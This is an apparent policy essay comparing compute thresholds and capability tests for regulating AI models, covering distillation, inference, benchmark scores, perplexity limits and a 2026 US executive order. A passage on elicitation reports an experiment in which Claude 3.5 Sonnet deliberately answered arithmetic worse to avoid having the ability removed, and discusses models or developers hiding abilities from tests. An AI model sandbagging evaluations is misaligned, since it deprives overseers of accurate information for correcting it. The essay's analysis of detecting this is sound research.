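*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. Simply adding inference compute to training compute would not achieve this. The hundred attempts above amount to about a ten-millionth of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the model, so counting them would almost never push it over a threshold. A regulator could instead add up the compute used for every user's requests. That total might be large, since the same paper cites a report of about four units of inference compute for every unit of training compute, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity.

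Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore convert inference into the training compute it replaces. If the developer of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP raised its inference from the usual 10¹¹ or so operations to 10¹⁴, the regulator would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the European threshold. But the conversion rate depends on the task, and users often choose how much inference to buy, so a regulator would have to decide whether to classify a model by its typical user or its heaviest user. It would also have to monitor far more models, since hundreds are above 10²³ FLOP.

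Ord suggests a second, lower line, for example at 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, for models further trained to use large amounts of inference compute. This is easier to apply because it depends on what the developer did. It would probably cover gpt-oss-120b but not gpt-oss-20b. But as more developers train their models to reason, it would come close to lowering the line for all models, with the extra work that brings. Ord concedes that it would blur a clear boundary.

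*Beyond Training* surveys 20 measures for regulating inference directly, 15 of which have some commercial basis today. For example, the four large providers it covers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, already count the tokens in each request for billing, and a regulator could require them to keep and share those records. None of the measures is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself, and those that depend on a provider are less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. These measures could supplement a compute threshold, but most regulate how people use a model and would not determine which models should face extra duties.

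### Whose compute counts in distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from answers that a "teacher" model has already worked out, so it can reach a given level of capability with less training than it would need on ordinary text.

Estimates of the saving vary widely. In one experiment cited by Pistillo and Villalobos, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. Their higher estimate, about tenfold, rests partly on comparisons of model size, such as a student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as capable. They also cite work on reinforcement learning in which a student with several teachers matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth as many steps. Tenfold is better read as an upper estimate than a typical one.

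Suppose a company used Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of text, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on that text. Writing the text would take about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and training the smaller model about 4.8 × 10²². If the company kept the text private, the European Commission would count both, for a total of about 8.6 × 10²³. That is about 2 percent of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which the Commission would not count.

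Leaving out the teacher's training compute seems wrong if the total is supposed to indicate capability, because much of what the student can do came from that training. But if it counted in full, a student small enough to run on a phone would carry its teacher's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and come under Europe's heaviest duties, however little it had learned. The student's developer might not know the teacher's total. Much of the text on the internet also now comes from language models, so almost any new model has learned something from teachers its developer didn't choose.

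Pistillo and Villalobos would rather cover every student whose teacher is above the line, or set a line ten times lower for students, than add the two totals. The first remedy would cover a company that trains a very large teacher, never releases it and sells only the student. But it would also have imposed a frontier laboratory's duties on the six people who built Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of GPT-4. The New York legislature's $5 million minimum for distillation exempts projects of that size, but it would also exempt the student in the example, which would cost only about $1.1 million by the earlier calculation for H100 chips.

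The lower line has a different weakness because someone must decide what counts as a distilled model. A developer could use a teacher's answers for 1 percent of the training text or for all of it, and the saving would vary with the share. A more workable approach might be to count the compute used to write the text, as the Commission does, and to treat a powerful teacher as a reason to examine the student. The EU's AI Act leaves room for this because it allows for benchmarks and other evidence besides compute, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick. A capable student could therefore still fall under the rules.

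A laboratory can also combine distillation with heavy inference by running a model with a large inference budget, training a new version to give the same answers without the extra inference, and repeating the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way over 29 million games. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory do this successfully with language models, and he lists several reasons it might stall. Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions for it have improved, partly because the cost of reaching a given level of performance on one set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year. The European count handles this case fairly well, because each round of privately generated text would raise the total.

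### Small changes with large effects

Fine-tuning was a clear gap in the American order, which did not say whether the compute for it counted. Pistillo and Villalobos derive their 15 percent rule from the smallest improvement a test could reliably detect. In DeepMind's 2022 study of model scaling, the measured error varied by about 1 percent, so they look for a fall of 2 percent. They take error to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, which gives:

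compute needed = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

The increase is 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15. They want to exempt smaller amounts because fine-tuning is so common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama alone.

The AI Act and California's SB 53 now count fine-tuning towards the total, which makes most of this remedy unnecessary, although the European one-third rule still exempts many firms that modify somebody else's model. Even a full count can miss large improvements. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of its pre-training compute, which would hardly change the total. A small average fall in error is also a poor guide to whether a model has gained a particular dangerous skill.

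A developer can gain a lot from very little compute after pre-training, but it can also double the total and gain little. According to Ord, xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, about 10²⁶ FLOP, and he saw no significant improvement in performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference have both become more important since lawmakers adopted it.

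Model expansion is a smaller gap. A developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training, and the larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. The AI Act's cumulative total would probably include the compute for both stages, but it would not adjust for the reduction in compute that expansion allows. Even a 76 percent reduction, the high end of the range, is less than two years of algorithmic progress would bring at the usual estimated rate, so a regulator who already reviews the threshold regularly may not need a special rule for expansion.

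### Narrow models

Biological models can matter at far lower compute than general ones. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the example of xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences whose training compute, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, was six times the American order's line for biological models. The same amount was 6 percent of the European line for systemic risk and 0.6 percent of the Californian one. At the earlier rates for H100 chips, a run of that size would cost about $800,000. By mid-2024, many other biological models were within a factor of ten of the American line of 10²³ FLOP.

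This does not mean that xTrimoPGLM was dangerous. Hooker writes that models near or above the biological line did not seem to pose clearly different risks from earlier ones, so the line probably produced false alarms and may have been set too low. The definition also left out models that probably had similar abilities, such as Galactica-120B, which could work with biological sequences although they were not the main part of its training data.

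The relation between compute and ability varies by field. Hooker notes that models for computer code typically need less compute, while multilingual models need more for each language they add. A single compute threshold may therefore place a heavier burden on developers who want to serve speakers of smaller languages.

Replacing compute with a test of general ability would not solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. They suggest that a rule could set several thresholds, some tied to particular risks, and cover any system that meets at least one.

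### Hooker's critique after two years

Hooker's July 2024 essay became the best-known attack on compute thresholds. She argued that the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that no government had justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, an AI company that such rules might affect. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, usefully separates the claim that compute may be a poor guide to capability from the claim that capability may be a poor guide to risk.

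Hooker's argument about capability relied heavily on small models that beat larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B outscored Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outscored BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. These examples are weaker arguments against the laws than they look, because they compare models by size rather than by the training compute the laws use.

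Later models partly support Hooker. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 although it probably took less compute to train, and the gpt-oss models reason well despite being below the European line. Ruiloba Portilla's results seem to contradict her, since models trained with more compute scored higher. But that analysis compares only the ten best results in each band of compute, which leaves out weak large models like the ones she cited. It also pools models released at different times, so part of the advantage may come from newer methods. The two gpt-oss models avoid this second problem because the same company released them on the same day, and the one trained with nine times more compute did better on every test. Compute is still a decent guide to which models are more capable among those of similar age and quality, but it is much worse at predicting what a model trained with a given number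 of FLOP can do.

Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict how much compute would produce a dangerous ability. Scaling laws reliably predict a model's error in predicting text, though researchers often fit them to fewer than a hundred models. Performance in generating code has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic. This remains her strongest point, because setting a legal threshold requires predicting performance on practical tasks several years ahead, where the evidence is weakest.

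Some of her other objections are now out of date. She complained that the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covered no existing model and that the thresholds might end up having no practical effect. Grok-3 has since passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and other models probably have too. She also objected that the laws didn't explain how to count operations. The European Commission explained much of this in its 2025 guidelines, though gaps remain.

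The argument that training compute does not fully capture risk has held up well. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. Companies also combine models with search tools, databases and other models, and the combined system may be much more capable than any of its parts. Hooker asked whether the compute of all those parts should count toward a threshold. European and American laws still mainly classify individual models.

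Her alternative was to rank models each year on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The European Union defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 percent of the median, so the line moves with incomes. But officials would have to agree on which models to count. Hugging Face hosted more than a million models at the end of 2024, and 5 percent of a million is 50,000. If officials ranked only notable models, they would first need a rule for deciding which models are notable.

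### The case for a rough filter

Like Heim and Koessler, other defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these errors but argue that they are acceptable in a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to the critics, proposes using the line only to choose which models developers must test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that compute should not decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. Under that arrangement, the developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some extra testing, but missing a dangerous model below the line is more serious because nobody might examine it.

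Transformer also argues that the alternatives would be worse. A model's user numbers and demonstrated impact are known only after release, when it may already have caused harm. Spending is known earlier but, in Transformer's view, tracks performance less closely than compute does. Testing every new model would avoid the need for a proxy, but it would require thousands of evaluations, mostly of models that pose little danger, and many start-ups couldn't afford them. Heim and Koessler likewise think it is misguided to choose between compute and capability thresholds, since they see capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds.

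Frontier training is also hard to hide because it is so expensive. Transformer argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. This is persuasive for the most expensive models, but less so for the gaps described above, nearly all of which involve models that were cheap to train. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that reinforcement learning needs less communication between machines, which makes it easier to spread training over several sites.

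The two sides are partly arguing about different moments. Transformer explicitly focuses on the first appearance of a new danger, which it expects in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. A threshold is reasonably good at catching those models. Once a large model has shown an ability, other developers may reproduce it with less compute, through distillation or better methods, and the threshold is much less likely to catch those later models. GPT-5 suggests that a threshold could miss even a first appearance, because a company's most capable model may not be the one trained with the most compute.

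Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a promising improvement. It adjusts a model's operation count for how efficiently the developer used those operations, so better methods raise the total. The remedies in Pistillo and Villalobos's table work similarly. The adjustment would correct some errors, but someone has to estimate that efficiency, usually by measuring what the model can do. An early draft of California's SB 1047 went further and covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced that clause with fixed figures. Transformer calls a performance clause like this a fudge but would accept it.

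### Errors of the number and errors of the measure

A regulator can fix some of these failures by moving the line or counting more operations. These include omitted fine-tuning, the compute saved by expansion, and a badly placed line for biology. A regulator can also correct for the steady drift caused by algorithmic progress, at least if it knows the rate and has decided which way the line should move.

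Training compute is a flawed measure of ability because distillation, heavy inference and very efficient fine-tuning change what a model can do without a matching change in its own training compute. Two models with the same total can therefore have very different abilities. Narrow models are also a problem, because the same total means something different in biology than in general language. Lowering the European threshold to 6 × 10²³ FLOP would cover xTrimoPGLM, if the law applied to such models, but it would also cover gpt-oss-120b and many other general models. It would still miss gpt-oss-20b, however much inference its users ran.

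Wherever the threshold is set, there is therefore a tradeoff between the first two of the four tests, catching dangerous cases and sparing harmless ones. A compute threshold can still do well enough on both if the danger is concentrated in the largest models, as lawmakers assumed in 2023. Any single threshold performs worse as it becomes easier for smaller models to acquire the same abilities.

Compute does better on the third test, whether an authority can act before harm occurs. A developer knows its planned training compute, but it can't know how much inference future users will buy. It can still test the finished model with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the European code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take inference into account, but that helps only with models the law already covers.

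The proposed repairs would lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive on the fourth test, whether an outsider can check the trigger. To apply a special rule for distilled models, an inspector would need to know where the training text came from. Records of chips and electricity don't show that, and the student model's weights alone would seldom show which model it was distilled from.

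## How a capability threshold is built and where it fails

A regulator who uses a capability threshold tests the finished model instead of counting the operations used to train it. One main approach is to compare the model's general ability with that of the strongest models available, using a broad mix of tests. The other is to measure a single dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to general ability, while AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for dangerous abilities.

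### A score for general ability

Article 51 of the AI Act contains no method for measuring whether a model matches the most advanced ones. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests one. The method combines a model's scores on several benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number and compares it with the number for a reference model.

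A group of experts could choose the benchmarks. Each should measure general ability, be widely accepted and cover skills that the others don't. The suggested limit for running each one is about $1,000 or three days of one person's work. The worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions on many subjects. GPQA-diamond has hard science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a mathematics problem set, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. A full version would add tests in which the model works as an agent, using tools to fix software or build machine-learning systems.

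Hobbhahn and colleagues collected benchmark scores for 33 models. They standardised the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the average and dividing by a measure of their spread, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count more than the others. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the standardised scores that differs most between models. They interpret this sum, called the first principal component, as general capability, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. It accounted for 69 percent of the variation in their data, and the second component accounted for 18 percent.

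For a model with score xᵢ on benchmark i, the calculation is:

capability score = sum over all benchmarks of pᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) ÷ sᵢ

Here mᵢ is the average score on the benchmark, sᵢ is the spread and pᵢ is the weight from the principal component analysis. None of these changes once the regulator has its table of models, so the calculation simplifies. With benchmark scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, it becomes:

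capability score = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH level 5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond − 5.25

A model with average results on all four benchmarks scores 0, and one with perfect results would score 4.90. The study uses GPT-4o's score, 0.99, as its threshold. GPT-4o is only an example, because under the study's proposal the regulator would choose the reference model on grounds of law, policy and risk. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because scores on that benchmark were closest together. After standardisation, the four benchmarks have almost equal weights, and the study offers a plain average as a simpler alternative.

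The table applies the formula to two models that appeared earlier. The scores are illustrative because they come from the study's test runs, which the study describes as a proof of concept with many known failures.

| | Multiplier | Qwen-2.5 72B score | Contribution | Llama 3.1 405B score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.714 | 1.856 | 0.732 | 1.903 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.449 | 1.468 | 0.359 | 1.174 |
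| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.603 | 1.387 | 0.452 | 1.040 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.823 | 1.630 | 0.829 | 1.641 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Capability score | | | 1.09 | | 0.51 |

Qwen-2.5 72B scores above the capability threshold of 0.99, and Llama 3.1 405B scores well below it. But Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is under the European compute threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the threshold amount. If these scores are roughly right, the compute threshold covers the weaker model but not the stronger one.

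The ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, about 96 percent of pairs of models stayed in the same order, and with only two benchmarks left, about 90 percent or more still did. But a small difference in score can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and three or four more correct answers to the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it over the threshold.

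Testing every new model in full would be expensive, which was one of Transformer's arguments for using compute. The study therefore proposes starting with MMLU-Pro alone and stopping if a model scores below, for example, 65 percent. A model that scores higher would take the science and mathematics tests next. Only models that did well enough on those would need the agent tests, which cost the most.

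### Saturation

Benchmarks can become obsolete within a few years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. The practical limit is about 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A benchmark this close to its limit is saturated: it no longer separates the leading models.

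Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. Because MMLU contains faulty questions, it would never meet this condition with a ceiling of 100 percent, so they would let the regulator lower the ceiling to account for such questions. They thought HumanEval might already be saturated by May 2025.

When benchmarks saturate, meaning that models answer nearly every question correctly, the capability score has little room left to separate those models. A model that answers 95 percent of the questions correctly on all four benchmarks would score 4.39, and one that answers 99 percent correctly would score 4.80. That difference is smaller than the one between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, even if the model scoring 4.80 can do far harder work than the one scoring 4.39.

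A threshold of 0.99 would still exclude weak models, but in time nearly every important new model would exceed it. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, so the regulator would have to keep raising the threshold, and it would soon reach the part of the scale where the benchmarks can't tell models apart. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months.

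Changing the reference model could change the legal status of many models at once. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models are at or above the threshold. By July 2025 the authors thought OpenAI's reasoning model o1 would be a more realistic reference. If the regulator used o1-preview, the early version of o1 in their data, only two models would still meet the threshold. The other seven would lose their classification even though they were as capable as before. The same could happen with a compute threshold tied to the largest training run.

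Replacing the benchmarks also makes it hard to compare scores from different years. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduces this problem. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, the index can place a model on a common scale using any subset of the benchmarks. As long as some models have been scored on both old and new benchmarks, a regulator could replace saturated ones and keep the threshold at the same level of ability.

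### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of general ability that needs no set of exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model did not see in training and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

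log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean better predictions. Log-perplexity is the loss used in scaling laws, and developers measure it after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

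OpenAI published its own figures with the essay. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

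Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and require a company to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

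Better pre-training methods let a developer reach a given perplexity with fewer operations, which weakens a compute threshold but not a perplexity limit. A developer can also track perplexity during training and stop before the model crosses the limit, which is hard to do with benchmarks for finished models.

Figures disclosed by Anthropic make this advantage more important. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The compute thresholds in California and South Korea would therefore miss some of the year's most capable models.

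Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Faisal gives the results:

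| OpenAI model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so most of its progress in that period came after pre-training. Although a low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, a model with a high loss may also be strong.

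Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into tokens, or trained on data that raised its model's perplexity less obviously. Customers never see a model's perplexity, so a company would lose no sales by reporting a high one.

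A limit on pre-training would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

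Pachocki acknowledged some of these problems, including progress outside pre-training and the difficulty of comparing companies. OpenAI measured its models on its own unpublished code, while Anthropic used different data, so an outsider can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this comparison problem fairly easily by making a shared set of texts.

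Larsen and colleagues worry more about research that continues while the limit is in force. Companies would keep finding better training methods without using them, and could make very rapid progress if they later broke the agreement or it was relaxed. Others might steal the methods in the meantime. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raises a similar concern. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because companies could amend an imperfect standard later, but they want an independent judge and would prefer to limit research on pre-training methods as well.

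Kaplan would add three measurements to loss: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. The added measurements would cover capabilities gained through reinforcement learning, which loss misses. But a developer can obtain most of them only when the model is finished, so the proposal would lose much of perplexity's advantage.

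### From a described harm to a test

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) warns, as Brundage and colleagues do, that a model can be dangerous without scoring well on general tests. Companies have therefore written safety frameworks that set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. Each framework describes in advance what a model would have to be able to do for the company to need stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

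Evaluators test this with a safe simulation, since they can't ask people to make a weapon. They work out the steps an attacker would have to complete and design the simulation around the most important ones. One group of novices attempts it with the model's help and another without. The difference in their success rates, often called uplift, is an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker.

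Suppose each group has 20 people, and ten succeed with the model while four succeed without it. Success is two and a half times as common with the model, but with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 58 percentage points. The company also has to decide beforehand how much uplift is too much, whether the simulation is realistic and whether its volunteers resemble the people it is worried about. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about publication suggests recruiting people with enough skill to use the help but not enough to manage alone.

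Anthropic applied such a threshold when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its framework required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain these weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do so, but it could not rule this out through testing, as it had for earlier models. It therefore treated the threshold as crossed. It better protected the model's weights against theft and added measures to stop the model from helping with weapons.

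This was a cautious way to handle an unclear result, and a voluntary policy can easily allow for it. A law could also impose duties whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability, but a developer might then face them because its tests were poor rather than because its model was dangerous. If the law instead required proof that the model was dangerous, a developer would have less reason to test thoroughly.

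### Why a test can miss an ability

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role governments and companies expect of them. One problem is that by the time a company has results for a finished model, it has already spent the money on training, thieves may be trying to steal the weights, and staff may be using the model. Testing before release can prevent harm from public use, but it comes too late for some of these risks.

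Companies can test partly trained versions. Kaplan notes that companies can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, though the o3 example shows how much reinforcement learning can add afterwards. Faisal describes another remedy, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If a new model could help build more advanced ones, companies would wait a set number of days after training before using it for AI research. This would give evaluators some time to finish their work.

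Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort that evaluators make to draw out the most a model can do. In the Joint Research Centre study, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33 models, below the much smaller Llama-3 8B, although DeepSeek had built it from a model that came fifth. R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models of its time, but it kept running out of tokens before it could give an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues reported the problem themselves, and anyone who knew the model would have seen that the result was wrong. An evaluator might not notice a smaller error, or one that affected an unfamiliar model.

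Hobbhahn and colleagues propose detailed instructions to make results comparable. On question-and-answer tests, the model would reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and evaluators would average three runs on most benchmarks. On agent tests, the model would have a command line, a programming tool and a file editor. The proposal doesn't require the best possible set-up, because the tests only need to rank models against one another.

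A threshold for a dangerous ability needs more thorough elicitation, because an attacker may have more time and better methods than the evaluator. The forum post *claude 3 5 sonnet* raised this concern about an earlier Anthropic model. The British government's AI institute had tested the model with apparently limited access, so users might eventually find dangerous abilities that the institute could not. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers weaken or switch off a model's safety filters. Evaluators can also give the model a large inference budget, fine-tune it for the task, and repeat the tests as better techniques appear. Even then, a failed attempt shows only that the methods they tried didn't draw out the ability.

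Developers may also want a low score, and could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark or test it half-heartedly. Because companies use general benchmark scores to attract customers, Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this on those benchmarks. They would also prohibit training on the test questions, use statistical checks and whistleblower reports to detect it, and let the regulator keep some questions secret. If the regulator got much better results than the developer with the same method, the regulator's results would count.

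A developer's concern for its reputation is a much weaker safeguard when the test concerns weapons or hacking. Few customers want a model that is good at planning a biological attack, and a low score makes the developer look responsible. A company that is honest about its model's general ability may therefore still be tempted to test dangerous abilities carelessly, so secret questions and independent testing are more important for these tests.

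A model could also lower its own score if it recognised a test and had a reason to do badly. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, an evaluation company that Hobbhahn co-founded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got many more arithmetic questions wrong after it read that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. The experiment shows that a model can underperform without its developer telling it to, but not how often this happens in ordinary testing, because the experimenters gave the model that information.

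Evaluators can make tests more like ordinary use, examine the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare its test results with its behaviour after release. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also give the model a small amount of extra training designed to bring out what it already knows. If its score then rose much faster than that training could explain, the original result was probably too low. This check is meant for companies that deliberately hide a model's abilities, but it could also help when the model itself is hiding them. These checks require much more access than counting operations does, so it is harder for an outsider to confirm that a model is below a capability threshold.

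### Choosing which abilities count

Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires first deciding which abilities are dangerous. According to Vanschoren, the European code of practice for advanced models names four kinds of risk that developers must always assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. AI Luminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard. A model that passes every test for one list might still fail a test for another.

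The available tests also affect which capabilities a regulator can put on the list. Vanschoren considers tests for hacking fairly mature but tests for manipulation still at an early stage. One survey found 144 sets of safety tests, many of which are very narrow or include questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. A regulator could set a threshold for hacking with some confidence, but tests would currently provide little support for a threshold for manipulation.

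This brings back part of the scoping problem from the debate about papers, in an easier form. Nothing in the paper on cheaper training showed an official that it would help hackers, but an evaluator can test whether the resulting model finds security holes in software. The test still doesn't show who will use the model, so a threshold for this ability would cover a useful security tool as well as a dangerous one.

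The choice of benchmarks shapes a threshold for general ability much as a list would. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that mathematics tests alone would be too narrow, and that coding tests would be of little use for assessing ability in biology. Perplexity also depends on the choice of text. OpenAI measures it on computer code, so a model trained only on protein sequences would do very badly, even if it could help someone design a toxin.

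Fixed tests of either kind can also miss dangers nobody anticipated. Vanschoren therefore recommends having experts attack models however they choose, and continuing to monitor them after release. Regulators could add newly discovered hazards to the list, but by then people might have been using the models for months.

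## The United States' turn to a classified capability test in 2026

In June 2026 the United States government based a capability threshold on hacking, one of the abilities that evaluators can test fairly well. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos, a model whose apparent skill at breaking into computer systems raised concerns about who should have it. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains no compute figure. The order gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets that threshold after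 consulting other officials.

The order told officials to design a voluntary framework, and it imposes no duties on developers whose models cross the threshold. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

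The result is a staged release, as with GPT-2, but the delay has a more definite purpose. The order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access gives such defenders time to find and patch flaws in their own systems. Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about borrowing disclosure norms from computer security apply less here, since the targets are software that someone can patch.

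Under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The clause limits only what the order authorises. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that the clause does not mention export controls, and that a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them.

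### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

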